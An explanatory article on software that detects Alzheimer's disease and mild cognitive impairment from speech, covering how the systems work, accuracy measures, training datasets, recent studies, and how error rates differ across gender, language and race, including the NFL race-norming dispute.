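# Speech-based detection of Alzheimer's disease: misdiagnosis and unequal accuracy across gender and language groups

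## How software looks for Alzheimer's disease in speech

Speech-based detection of Alzheimer's disease uses software to estimate from a recording whether the speaker has the disease or a milder decline in memory and thinking. The speaker describes a picture, retells a story or names as many animals as possible. The software then measures the voice, pauses and words, and converts the measurements into a score. Research on the method grew rapidly after about 2010. It appeals to researchers because anyone with a telephone can supply a recording, while the established tests need a specialist, a scanner or a needle.

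The programs miss some people who have Alzheimer's disease and flag some who don't. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that these errors are more common for some speakers than for others, depending on age, education, depression, language and gender, though the studies disagree about gender. Knowing what the software measures and whose voices its developers had available for training helps explain where these gaps could come from.

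### The disease and its diagnosis

Dementia is a loss of memory, language or judgement severe enough to disrupt daily life, and Alzheimer's disease (AD) is its most common cause. In the brains of people with AD, a protein fragment called amyloid-β builds up into plaques, another protein, tau, forms tangles, and nerve cells die. The build-up begins about 17 years before symptoms appear, according to *Ten Years of Research on Automatic Voice and Speech Analysis* (Martínez-Nicolás, Llorente and colleagues, 2021). Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet seriously disrupt daily life. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* (2026) reports that between 3 and 15 percent of people with MCI develop AD each year.

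A doctor who suspects dementia normally takes a history and orders neuropsychological tests, which are mostly paper tests given in person by a trained clinician. *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment* (Heitz, Engler and Langer, 2026) describes these tests as slow, burdensome for patients and unsuited to frequent repetition. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is much shorter. It is scored from 0 to 30, and a score below 24 conventionally indicates impairment. PET brain scans and spinal fluid samples can detect the two proteins, and blood tests are becoming available. In a study of nearly 2,700 adults without impairment, a very high level of one tau marker, p-tau217, was associated with a ten-year risk of about 78 percent (Patient Care Online, 2026). The marker is used for prognosis, not as a stand-alone screening test.

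The main argument for a cheap first test is that many people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI) are never diagnosed. *Listening for Alzheimer's clues* puts the undiagnosed share of dementia cases in older adults at 39.5 percent, and only 8 percent of older Americans with MCI have a formal diagnosis.

A positive result on such a screening test means that the person should see a specialist. It does not establish the cause, which could be AD, depression or a stroke, and there may be nothing wrong. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement about the cause, after further tests have made the alternatives unlikely. Speech research tends to blur this difference, because the label "AD" in many datasets stands for a clinical diagnosis that no biomarker has confirmed. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer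 and colleagues (2026) labelled people as impaired if their MMSE score was under 24, so their models learned, strictly speaking, to predict a low MMSE score. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* (2026) is an exception, because its patients' diagnoses are based on amyloid and tau in the spinal fluid.

### Why the disease changes speech

To talk, a person has to recall what things are, find words for them, hold the sentence in working memory and control their breath, tongue and lips, all at once. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (2026), a review of early detection in primary care, concludes that cognitive decline may therefore affect both what people say and how they say it.

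*Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline* (Cassella, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Adolfo García on how AD usually affects speech. People with AD make more errors of meaning when they name things, produce fewer words and rely on common, generic ones. They pause longer and more often to find words, and their stories become less informative. Articulation and much of the grammar survive in the mild stages, so a patient can sound fluent. Describing a drawing of a kitchen, a patient might say "he's getting something up there", where a healthy speaker would say that a boy on a stool is stealing cookies.

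*Linguistic Markers in Spontaneous Speech* (2025), a review, links slower speech and more pauses to amyloid and tau, even in people without symptoms. For *ADCeleb*, Gao, Favaro and colleagues (2025) collected online interviews with 40 public figures who later disclosed an AD diagnosis and with 40 matched controls. In interviews from six to ten years before diagnosis, the best transcript-based model classified 73 percent of the speakers correctly and the best audio-based model 67 percent. One to five years before diagnosis, the figures were 75 and 72 percent, and a combination of models reached 80. The researchers infer that language deteriorates before the voice does. But each period had fewer than 40 speakers per group, so the six-point difference in the earlier period amounts to about four people.

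All of these signs can also occur in people without AD. Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues note that normal ageing brings more pauses. It also brings more jitter and shimmer, the small cycle-to-cycle variations in a voice's pitch period and loudness. With age, the pitch of women's voices drops from roughly 248 to 175 hertz, while men's rises from about 110 to between 135 and 160. A rule about pitch that fits older men could therefore be wrong for older women.

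Depression is even harder to separate from AD. It changes the speed of speech and the placing of pauses, as Komsan Jandamit (จันทมิตร, 2026) explained in *"เสียง" บอกโรคได้ ?* ("Can the voice reveal disease?") for the Thai broadcaster Thai PBS. Gulzar and colleagues put the share of AD patients with depressive symptoms at 30 to 50 percent, so a slow, halting speaker may have either condition or both. Hearing loss can spoil a test because the person mishears the instructions, but it is also a known risk factor for dementia, as HealthDay's *Voice changes might be a warning sign of impending brain decline* (2026) points out. A person speaking a second language may search for words, pause in mid-sentence and fall back on common vocabulary, much like the AD patients García describes.

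Researchers often deal with these complications by excluding the people affected. Tavakoli, Dadgostar and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Identification of APOE-ε4 Carrier Status in Cognitively Normal Adults*, admitted only native speakers of American English with no history of speech, hearing, psychiatric or neurological disorders. They list multilingualism, hearing and depression among the influences that future studies need to examine. Excluding these groups reduces confounding but leaves the method untested on the people it seems most likely to misclassify.

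### One recording, from task to referral

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) describes SpeechCARE-AGF, a system from Columbia University, in enough detail for a reader to follow a single recording through it.

The recording begins with a task that prompts the person to speak. The most common is describing the "Cookie Theft" drawing, a kitchen scene from a standard test for language disorders. *Beyond Individual Features* (2026) explains that this task is popular because people talk freely but about the same content, so their descriptions can be compared. Other tasks include story recall, reading aloud and verbal fluency, such as naming animals. Some tasks need no examiner. In *Speech based digital cognitive assessment* (2026), 736 people from five European cohorts did word-learning and fluency tasks over an automated telephone line or an app.

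The Columbia system takes at most 30 seconds of audio and filters out sound above 8 kilohertz to reduce noise. OpenAI's Whisper, an automatic speech recognition program, then transcribes the audio. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language. In a sample the researchers checked, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the words spoken) was 0.13 for English, 0.35 for Spanish and 0.86 for Mandarin, though the Mandarin figure came from only nine recordings. Any program that analyses the transcript treats each error as something the speaker said.

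The next step is to remove the interviewer's voice. Otherwise, a classifier can pick up on the interviewer's prompts, which are probably more frequent when a patient is struggling. The Columbia team gave the time-stamped transcript to a large language model, which sorted the sentences by speaker and identified the patient from the wording. On hand-labelled conversations, this method assigned about 9 percent of words to the wrong speaker. The team also removed 22 recordings that contained only a clinician's speech.

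Software can describe the remaining material, the patient's audio and words, in two ways. The older way is to compute features that people defined in advance. Acoustic features describe the sound, including pitch, jitter, shimmer, speech rate and the fraction of time spent in silence. A standard set called eGeMAPS has 88 of them. Linguistic features come from the transcript. Heitz and colleagues used one called the moving-average type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a short window divided by the total number of words in it, averaged as the window slides along the transcript. A speaker who keeps repeating words like "thing" and "there" gets a low value.

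Newer systems use a pretrained neural network to represent speech. Wav2vec 2.0, for example, was trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech to predict hidden stretches of audio from the surrounding audio. For every 20 milliseconds of a new recording, it produces a speech embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Embeddings usually work better than hand-made features, but no single number in them has a plain meaning like "pause length". This makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to illness or to something else about the speaker, such as sex or accent.

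SpeechCARE-AGF uses one embedding network for the sound and one for the text. The audio network copes badly with long recordings, so the system cuts the clip into overlapping five-second pieces and joins the results. Each branch then produces its own scores for the three possible answers (healthy, MCI, AD); call them *o*<sub>A</sub> for the audio and *o*<sub>L</sub> for the language. A small additional network, the gate, looks at both branches and sets two weights, α<sub>A</sub> and α<sub>L</sub>, which add up to one. The output is

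softmax(α<sub>L</sub> *o*<sub>L</sub> + α<sub>A</sub> *o*<sub>A</sub>),

where softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. The weights differ from recording to recording, so the sound can count for more in one person's result and the words in another's.

Suppose the network gives one speaker probabilities of 0.55 for healthy, 0.30 for MCI and 0.15 for AD. Healthy is the most likely single answer, but the probability of some impairment is 0.45. A clinic that refers everyone above 0.40 would send this person to a specialist, while a clinic with a threshold of 0.50 would not. Whoever sets the threshold, rather than the network, decides how many healthy people to alarm for each patient found.

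### Counting the errors

Take an invented group of 100 people, 20 of them impaired, and a tool that gives these results:

| | Tool flags | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Healthy | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| All | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of impaired people whom the tool flags (16 of 20, or 80 percent). Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears (68 of 80, or 85 percent). The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it wrongly flags (12 of 80, or 15 percent). Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who are impaired (16 of 28, or about 57 percent).

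Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 84 percent here, but a tool that labeled everyone healthy would score 80 percent. Accuracy can also hide the opposite error. One of Gulzar and colleagues' models, which used eGeMAPS features on a dataset with more patients than controls, had an accuracy of 59 percent. Its sensitivity was 94 percent and its specificity 5 percent, so it labeled almost everyone as ill. Many researchers therefore report the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50 percent, or the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is 0.67 for the table above.

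All these figures change when the threshold moves, but the AUC stays the same. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen impaired person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The 20 impaired and 80 healthy people make 1,600 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 means that the impaired person has the higher score in 1,280 of them. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

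### Whose voices the datasets hold

Much of this research relies on the Pitt corpus in the DementiaBank archive, in which English-speaking patients and controls describe the Cookie Theft picture. Studies use different parts of it. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* (2026) includes 168 people with AD and 98 healthy controls, and about two thirds of each group are women. The patients average 71.2 years of age and 12.2 years of education, and the controls average 64.7 and 14.0. Patients and controls differ more among the 229 speakers that Gulzar and colleagues used. Three quarters of the patients were 66 or older, compared with 40 percent of the controls, and 70 percent of the patients were women, compared with 57 percent of the controls. Of the 139 patients, 51 had depression scores above the clinical cut-off. A model trained on these recordings could classify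 speakers fairly well by recognising older voices.

The ADReSS challenges were designed to remove that shortcut. Their organisers chose Cookie Theft recordings from the Pitt corpus, with 156 speakers in the first round, and matched patients and controls for age and gender so that research teams could compare methods on equal terms. A later round, ADReSSo, supplied the audio without transcripts. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but the speakers are still a small group of English-speaking volunteers from one research programme.

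The largest of the common datasets comes from the PREPARE challenge of the US National Institute on Aging. Haghbin and colleagues report that it covers 2,058 people from ten collections, of whom 1,140 were healthy, 268 had MCI and 650 had AD. They were 46 to 99 years old, and 59.8 percent were female. About 80 percent of the recordings are in English, 17.5 percent in Spanish and 2 percent in Mandarin, and all the Mandarin speakers are labeled as having MCI. Information on education is missing for about 35 percent of the participants. Race is recorded for only about 8 percent, too few for any serious check of accuracy by race.

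### How accurate the tools are now

Haghbin and colleagues' two models sorted speakers in the PREPARE recordings into healthy, MCI and AD, with F1 scores of 70.9 and 71.5 out of 100. Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results. Their best speech model had an accuracy of 73.1 percent and an AUC of 0.80, and their best text model had an accuracy of 66.2 percent and an AUC of 0.74. Deciding only whether a speaker is impaired is easier. On the Pitt corpus, Gulzar and colleagues used wav2vec 2.0 embeddings to do this, and the average of sensitivity and specificity reached up to 80.6 percent.

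Some reported figures are much higher. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham announced in March 2026 that a model had identified people with MCI with about 99 percent accuracy. Columbia Magazine's *Would You Want to Know if Alzheimer's Were in Your Future?* credits the laboratory of Maryam Zolnoori with 90 percent for MCI, and Zolnoori is also the senior author of the paper with the F1 scores of about 71. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies involved different tasks and different people. The Boston result comes from 120 patients and 68 controls in a study of early-onset disease, and the hospital group calls it a proof of concept. The lower scores come from sorting short clips from ten collections into three categories, of which MCI is the middle one and the hardest to identify. For a 30-second recording of someone not selected for a study, a score in the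 seventies seems the safer guide.

Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in 2021. Most reported accuracy above 88 percent for Alzheimer's disease and above 80 percent for mild cognitive impairment. Some of the best results, up to 97 percent, came from 20 patients and 20 controls. Gulzar and colleagues list earlier systems that used only sound and scored between 66 and 74 percent. Small samples are still common. *Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures* (2026), for example, compares 33 patients with 33 controls.

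### The papers behind the headlines of autumn 2026

Several news stories in the autumn of 2026 suggested that a voice test for dementia was close. Cassella's ScienceAlert article of 29 November was based on a paper Heitz and colleagues had published that January. They recorded 1,003 older adults in Britain and the United States, gave them cognitive tests and trained models to predict the test results from two picture descriptions. The models identified people with unusually low language scores with an AUC of 0.81 (0.75 on participants held back for a final test). For memory, which AD usually damages first, the AUC was 0.59, not far above guessing.

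Cassella highlights vocabulary, and varied vocabulary was among the strongest linguistic predictors. But the speaker's education and which of the two countries they came from had more influence on the predicted language scores than any feature of their speech. Background facts alone explained 7 percent of the variation in language scores, and adding speech features brought this to 27 percent. The models also gave clearly lower scores to AD patients than to controls in the ADReSS recordings.

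A New York Times story was about Marziye Eshghi's laboratory in Boston. Other papers reprinted it from 16 November under titles such as Oman Observer's *Subtle changes in speech may help predict dementia risk* (2026). According to Jandamit's summary, software analysed more than 130 features of speech in 49 people without dementia and identified those at risk of AD with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for a conventional memory test. The target was biological risk in people who were still well. *Detecting Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease Risk in Cognitively Normal Adults Using Speech Acoustics* (2026), a conference-length abstract, covers the same topic and may be the source of the story, but it includes neither the number of participants nor the 77 percent figure.

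The laboratory's full paper of October 2026, by Tavakoli and colleagues, reports a different study of 80 healthy participants, 22 of whom carried APOE-ε4, the strongest genetic risk factor for late-onset AD. The model correctly identified 73 percent of the carriers and 95 percent of the non-carriers from their spontaneous speech. The researchers chose the acoustic features using data from all 80 people, including those they then tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. They warn against interpreting the result as detection of AD or as a prediction for any individual. An earlier paper on lip movements from the same laboratory, *Kinematic correlates of early speech motor changes in cognitively intact APOE-ε4 carriers* (2025), reports 87.5 percent accuracy in identifying carriers and calls its findings preliminary. Eshghi's employer, the MGH Institute of Health Professions, says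 in *Fast tracking Alzheimer's diagnosis through AI and speech* that the next step is validation in larger and more diverse populations.

The "speech clock" in Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* (2026) estimates a person's age from hundreds of speech and language patterns. In a study of nearly 3,000 Spanish-speaking adults, those who sounded older than they were had more cognitive problems and more dementia, and tended to live in worse social and economic circumstances. García, who co-founded a company that makes a speech-testing app, also co-wrote the paper that introduced the clock, published in *Science Advances* on 30 September.

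## How bias can enter, and what equal accuracy means

A person's voice and choice of words reflect their schooling, first language and circumstances as well as their health. Software that looks for illness in speech can therefore make more mistakes with some groups than with others, even if nobody intends it. In *Beyond the cut-off*, an opinion article on screening for mild cognitive impairment, Jerjes and Harding (2026) distinguish bias in a test from bias in how it is used. Measurement bias occurs when something other than the ability being tested, such as literacy or poor hearing, raises or lowers a score. Classification bias occurs when a clinic turns scores into decisions, because the same cut-off can produce more false positives in one group and more false negatives in another. They mostly discuss paper tests, but speech software has both problems and a few that paper tests don't.

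### Where bias can enter

A model learns what healthy speech sounds like from the healthy volunteers in its training data. If few of them have a certain accent, or few left school early, the model has few examples showing that such speech is normal. If group and diagnosis are linked in the data, a model can also use the group as a stand-in for the disease, which researchers call confounding. For example, all the Mandarin speakers in PREPARE had MCI, so a model could classify every one of them correctly by detecting the language. Pretrained networks have also been trained on speech that dementia researchers did not select. Gulzar and colleagues used a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, and they suspect that imbalances in these recordings affected their results, though they did not test this.

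The choice of task and features can also put a group at a disadvantage. A varied vocabulary may indicate health, but it also depends on education and on how well the speaker knows the language. In some tests, people have to name as many words as they can that begin with P. Somali and Arabic have no P sound. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* (Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy participant who answered almost entirely with words beginning with B. A program that counts valid answers would give this person a score close to zero.

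Transcription software also adds errors. At the word error rates that Haghbin and colleagues measured for Whisper, a 60-word description would contain about 8 errors in English and 21 in Spanish. A missing noun or a wrong word can look like a symptom of AD. The software can also bias the result the other way by tidying up a patient's broken sentence, which makes the transcript look healthier than the speech was.

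Someone then has to choose a threshold, usually from one sample of people, and apply it to others, for whom it can be much less accurate. *Estimates of probable dementia prevalence from population-based surveys* reports that the usual MMSE cut-off correctly classified 96 percent of people without dementia in one Australian study but only 60 percent in another. According to Jerjes and Harding, one cause is that researchers often define normal performance using unusually healthy controls. Ordinary patients with poor sleep, other illnesses or little schooling then score below the threshold.

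Finally, the clinician who reads the result may trust a positive result for one patient but attribute it to nerves or poor English for another. Illingworth and colleagues note that interpreters may also distort the clinician's impression by obscuring the instructions or the answers. The clinician's conclusion may later become a label in a dataset used to train another model.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

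Most fairness checks compare a model's answers with the diagnoses in the dataset, so they can't detect errors in those diagnoses. If a dataset labels people "impaired" because they scored low on a test, and many healthy members of one group score low on that test, a model can learn to mislabel them too and still look accurate.

One widely repeated figure suggests that such errors could be very large. According to Illingworth and colleagues, the MMSE falsely identified 42 percent of Black people as impaired, compared with 6 percent of White people. They took the figure from a 2014 article by Khan and Tadros on assessing older people from British ethnic minorities, which in turn relied on a 1990 study by Fillenbaum and colleagues in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. That study checked short screening tests against clinical evaluations of older Black and White Americans, so the figure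 often quoted about British patients comes from the United States.

Education probably explains part of the gap. Fillenbaum, Hughes and colleagues (1988), in *Relationship of health and demographic characteristics to Mini-Mental State examination score*, had already recommended adjusting MMSE scores, especially for education, to avoid overestimating impairment. *Mini-Mental State exam scores vary with education in blacks and whites* (1991) found this relationship in 258 Black and 100 White patients at two city hospital clinics. Many older Black Americans of that generation had attended segregated schools, so the 42 percent figure is a poor estimate for patients today. But Illingworth and colleagues cite a recent American study in which the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), another 30-point paper test, misclassified healthy Black participants twice as often as White ones.

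To see what the 1990 error rate would do to a speech model, take an invented group of 100 healthy and 20 impaired people. The MMSE correctly identifies all 20 impaired people but also fails 42 of the healthy ones. The dataset now has 62 people with the label "impaired" and 58 with the label "healthy". Compare a model that reproduces these labels exactly with one that is right about every person:

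| Model | Sensitivity according to the labels | Specificity according to the labels | Healthy people it really flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the MMSE labels | 100% | 100% | 42 of 100 |
| Is right about everyone | 32% | 100% | 0 of 100 |

The second model is perfect, but it seems to miss two thirds of the patients. In a group where only 6 percent of healthy people fail the MMSE, the first model would again reproduce every label, and the researchers would report that it is equally accurate in both groups, at 100 percent.

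How much this matters depends on how many people score near the cut-off. In Gulzar and colleagues' data, the MMSE cut-off was 24, while healthy controls averaged about 29 and patients about 18. Few people scored near the cut-off, so this kind of label error is probably rare there. The risk is greater in community samples, where borderline scores are common, and for models trained to predict test scores, like those of Heitz and colleagues.

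A specialist's diagnosis is a better label than a single test score, but it is not neutral. Jerjes and Harding describe a study of a racially diverse sample in which clinician consensus, fixed test criteria and statistical methods each produced a different number of MCI cases and a different association between MCI and race. Labels based on amyloid and tau avoid the effect of schooling on test scores, but they establish whether someone has the disease process, not whether that person is impaired. These labels may also need their own adjustments. *A world view*, a 2026 article on sociocultural diversity in dementia research, notes that researchers have raised ethical and scientific concerns about norms for biomarkers as well as for cognitive tests.

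### Four definitions of equal accuracy

Even with correct labels, "equally accurate for both groups" can mean several things. Let D = 1 for an impaired person and D = 0 for a healthy one, let F = 1 if the tool flags the person, and call the groups *a* and *b*. Then P(F = 1 | D = 1, *a*) is the probability that the tool flags an impaired person in group *a*.

Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity:

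P(F = 1 | D = 1, *a*) = P(F = 1 | D = 1, *b*).

An impaired person then has the same chance of detection in either group, but the tool may still flag far more healthy people in one of them. Equalized odds closes this gap by also requiring equal false positive rates:

P(F = 1 | D = 0, *a*) = P(F = 1 | D = 0, *b*).

Haghbin and colleagues used these two criteria to compare their models across gender, age, education and language.

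A patient who has just received a positive result has a different question, namely how likely it is to be right. Equal positive predictive value (PPV) requires the same answer in both groups:

P(D = 1 | F = 1, *a*) = P(D = 1 | F = 1, *b*).

Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. If S is the probability of impairment that the tool reports, then for every value *s*

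P(D = 1 | S = *s*, *a*) = P(D = 1 | S = *s*, *b*) = *s*.

Of all the people who receive a score of 30 percent, 30 percent should be impaired, whichever group they belong to.

### Why the definitions conflict

A tool can rarely meet all four criteria when the disease is more common in one group. Write π for the prevalence, the share of the group who are impaired. The odds that a positive result is correct are

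PPV / (1 − PPV) = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × π / (1 − π).

Equalized odds makes the first factor on the right the same for both groups. If π differs between them, the predictive values must differ too, unless the tool never flags a healthy person or never flags an impaired one.

A tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity could be used to screen two groups of 1,000 people each. If 5 percent of the first group are impaired, the tool correctly flags 40 of those 50 people and wrongly flags about 124 of the 950 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, is then about 25 percent. If 15 percent of the second group are impaired, the tool correctly flags 120 of those 150 people and wrongly flags about 111 of the 850 healthy ones, for a PPV of 52 percent. A positive result is more than twice as likely to be right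 in the second group, even though the error rates are identical. Raising the first group's PPV to 52 percent without losing sensitivity would require cutting its false positive rate from 13 percent to about 4 percent. The error rates would then differ between the groups, so equalized odds would no longer hold.

Age alone creates larger differences than this. The US Preventive Services Task Force (1996) cited North American studies that found dementia in 0.8 to 1.6 percent of people aged 65 to 74, 7 to 8 percent of those aged 75 to 84, and 18 to 32 percent of those over 85. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same tool would have PPVs of about 7, 33 and 67 percent. These figures are old and leave out MCI, but dementia still becomes much more common with age.

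Calibration conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Let *m*₁ be the average score of the impaired people in a group and *m*₀ the average score of the healthy ones. The average score of the whole group is then π*m*₁ + (1 − π)*m*₀. In a calibrated tool this average must equal π, because the reported probabilities have to match the number of people who are ill. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

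π / (1 − π) = *m*₀ / (1 − *m*₁).

If the average score for impaired people is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for healthy people, then the right-hand side is the same for both groups, and the prevalence must be too. The only exception is a perfect tool, which gives every impaired person a score of 1 and every healthy person 0.

For a first screening test, equal error rates seem the more useful goal, since no realistic tool could have the same predictive value at 65 and at 90. The clinic can still tell patients how often a positive result is right for people of their age. But that figure depends on the prevalence the clinic uses, which may contain the label errors described above. In the invented MMSE example, 52 percent of the group appear impaired, but only 17 percent are. *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress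 pathways* suggests that false diagnoses could partly explain why recorded dementia is more common among Black Americans than among White Americans. If so, a clinic that relied on the recorded prevalence would overestimate how often a positive result is right for Black patients.

### What a gap in false positives costs

Most people who take a screening test are healthy, so a modest gap in false positive rates affects many of them. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people from each of two groups, and prevalence is 10 percent and sensitivity 80 percent in both. The false positive rate is 13 percent in one group and 33 percent in the other, about as large a gap as one Illingworth and colleagues measured between groups of British speakers.

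| | False positive rate 13% | False positive rate 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people found | 800 | 800 |
| Impaired people missed | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 1,170 | 2,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 21% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity because it finds 800 patients in each group. But the second group has 1,800 more false alarms, each of which may lead to worry, further tests and a place in the queue for a specialist. For every patient found, the clinic has to see three to four healthy people in the second group and one to two in the first.

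### Misplaced thresholds and weaker separation

Error rates can differ between groups for two reasons, which need different remedies. The threshold may be wrong for one group, or the tool may be worse at telling that group's patients from its healthy members. Gulzar and colleagues use the AUC to distinguish these cases.

Three hypothetical groups illustrate the difference. In each group, the scores of healthy and impaired people follow bell curves of the same width. The clinic uses one threshold for all three groups.

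| Group | AUC | Healthy people flagged | Impaired people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 0.92 | 13% | 81% |
| Everyone's score is higher | 0.92 | 33% | 94% |
| Patients and healthy people score more alike | 0.76 | 13% | 45% |

In the second group, something unrelated to illness, perhaps an accent, raises everyone's score by the same amount. The order of the scores within the group stays the same, so the AUC does too. Raising the threshold for this group by that amount, or subtracting that amount from each score, gives the group exactly the same error rates as the reference group.

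No threshold can do this for the third group. Lowering the threshold until the tool finds 81 percent of the patients would also flag 45 percent of the healthy people. These speakers need a tool that uses more informative measurements, which may require recordings from more people like them, better transcription or a different task. Later experiments have tried several such changes to reduce the gaps.

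Pen-and-paper tests show the same problem. *A Scoping Review of Clinical Utility from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* describes a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, who used the memory part of the MoCA to separate people with very mild impairment from healthy people. The AUC was 0.80 for White participants and 0.70 for Black participants. The review suggests adjusting for education, which could help because education varies within each group, so the adjustment would change the order of the scores. Adding the same number of points to every Black participant's score would leave the AUC at 0.70 because the order within that group would stay the same.

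A group's AUC can be lower because the features suit that group badly, but also because its patients are less ill. Gulzar and colleagues report a lower AUC for women than for men, which they attribute to bias in the algorithm. But in their gender-balanced data, 14 of the 39 male patients were severely impaired, compared with 5 of the 39 female patients. Severe impairment is easier to detect from speech, so this difference could explain some of the gap.

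### Should each group have its own threshold?

If a threshold is wrong for one group, the obvious remedy is to change it for that group. Neuropsychologists have done something similar for decades with norms, which are tables of test scores from healthy people of a given age, education level and sometimes race. Comparing a patient with a lower-scoring reference group in effect lowers the cut-off for impairment.

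The main argument in favour is that a common cut-off harms healthy people. When Illingworth and colleagues gave the MoCA to 200 healthy adults from ethnic minority communities in Yorkshire, 47.5 percent scored below the standard cut-off of 26, and 19.5 percent still failed with a cut-off of 23. According to *A world view*, some studies have found that norms that account for native language and race or ethnicity improve diagnostic accuracy. A common cut-off is simple, and Jerjes and Harding accept that simplicity can be fair where resources are scarce, but they argue that a simple rule is of little help to the groups for whom it is systematically wrong.

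Moving the cut-off to flag fewer healthy people also makes the test miss more patients. In the second invented group above, the corrected cut-off reduces the share of healthy people flagged from 33 to 13 percent, but also reduces the share of patients found from 94 to 81 percent. Gasquoine (2009), in *Race-Norming of Neuropsychological Tests*, warned that nobody knew how norms for Black Americans affected false negatives, and that people might use the norms to justify treating racial groups as inferior or superior.

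These objections became a legal dispute in the United States. The National Football League (NFL) had agreed to pay more than $1 billion to retired players with brain disease, including dementia. The scoring system compared Black players with a separate, lower-scoring reference group, so a Black player needed a worse result than a White one to qualify. *Judge approves plan between NFL, players to eliminate racial bias* (Dale, 2022) reports that neurologists developed this system in the 1990s as a rough allowance for social and economic background and that, according to experts, those neurologists never meant it to determine payments.

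Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, two Black former players, sued the NFL in August 2020. *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia* (Leigh, 2020) reports that doctors approved by the league had found impairment equivalent to mild-to-moderate dementia in both men, but their claims failed once the adjustment for race brought their scores closer to normal. The judge dismissed the lawsuit but ordered the parties to deal with the problem, and in March 2022 she approved a plan to end the practice.

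The claims administrator then rescored the tests of 646 Black men without the racial adjustment. Nearly half now qualified, according to the Associated Press report *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests*. Sixty-one had results in the range for early to moderate dementia, with average awards of over $600,000. Nearly 250 had results in a milder range and could receive up to $35,000 in medical testing and treatment. This group had the best chance of success, because the men met the other conditions and would have qualified if they were White, so the proportion can't be applied to the thousands of other Black retirees. Rescoring also can't establish how many of the men had dementia, because their performance on the tests hadn't changed.

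Professional bodies have disagreed about whether test norms should include race. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) wants to remove it, but its *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor in Neuropsychological Test* (2021) warns that deleting race from the tables, or comparing everyone with White people, would not solve the problem. In June 2022, the Sports Neuropsychology Society and the National Academy of Neuropsychology argued in *A Joint Statement by the Sports Neuropsychology Society* that norms including race among other factors are acceptable, provided that clinicians use their judgement in choosing them. A missed diagnosis can delay a patient's treatment or deny a claimant fair compensation, while a false one can lead to needless medical intervention, and which error does more harm depends on the setting.

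All three organisations attribute the differences in scores to social conditions such as schooling and health care. They disagree on whether race is an acceptable substitute for these conditions until better measures exist. *Clinical Manifestations* (2023), a conference abstract, offers some evidence from 717 older adults followed for up to three annual visits. Classifications based on scores adjusted for age, sex, education and race or ethnicity predicted later decline in memory and executive function about as well as those based on unadjusted scores. The source of the norms mattered more. Norms from 397 people of Asian, Black, Latino and White background tracked memory decline better in all four groups than norms from 8,313 people, 84 percent of them White. The smaller sample came from the same study as the participants, which may have helped, but the result is evidence against assuming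 that a large reference group must be a good one.

One alternative is to measure the conditions directly. Leigh describes a proposal by the psychologist Katherine Possin to record the quality as well as the length of a person's education, along with their literacy, languages, occupation and access to health care. Another alternative is to change the test. The two-stage method in *Neuropsychological strategies for detecting early dementia* (2008) follows a short screen with a test of cued recall, and its sensitivity and specificity did not differ by race or education. Jerjes and Harding prefer a better test to any correction of the score. They accept adjustments for measured factors such as education if clinics report the effect on both kinds of error, and they consider race the least defensible basis for adjustment.

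Clinicians can also compare a person with their own earlier results. In *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3*, a study of 14,389 people, White participants had higher initial scores than African American participants on most tests, but the tests tracked change over time comparably in both groups. This comparison doesn't help at a first visit, and it isn't always reliable. Jerjes and Harding cite a study of Cantonese speakers in which some MoCA questions did not measure the same thing on repeated testing, with patterns that differed by education.

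For speech software, a threshold based on language is easier to defend than one based on race, since language directly affects the pauses and words that the software measures. The threshold would still have to reflect how well the person speaks the language of the test. In Illingworth and colleagues' study of 200 people, a single "ethnic minority" threshold would treat the 57 people recorded as having English as their first language the same as the 8 recorded as having only basic English.

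### How many people a comparison needs

Setting a fair threshold, or showing that an existing one is unfair, requires data from more people than most speech datasets include. Gulzar and colleagues used gender-balanced data that included 39 healthy women. They held out 30 percent of the recordings for each test, which leaves about 12 healthy women. If a model correctly classifies 9 of the 12 as healthy, its specificity for women is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 91 percent. The model could plausibly wrongly flag half of all healthy women, or fewer than one in ten.

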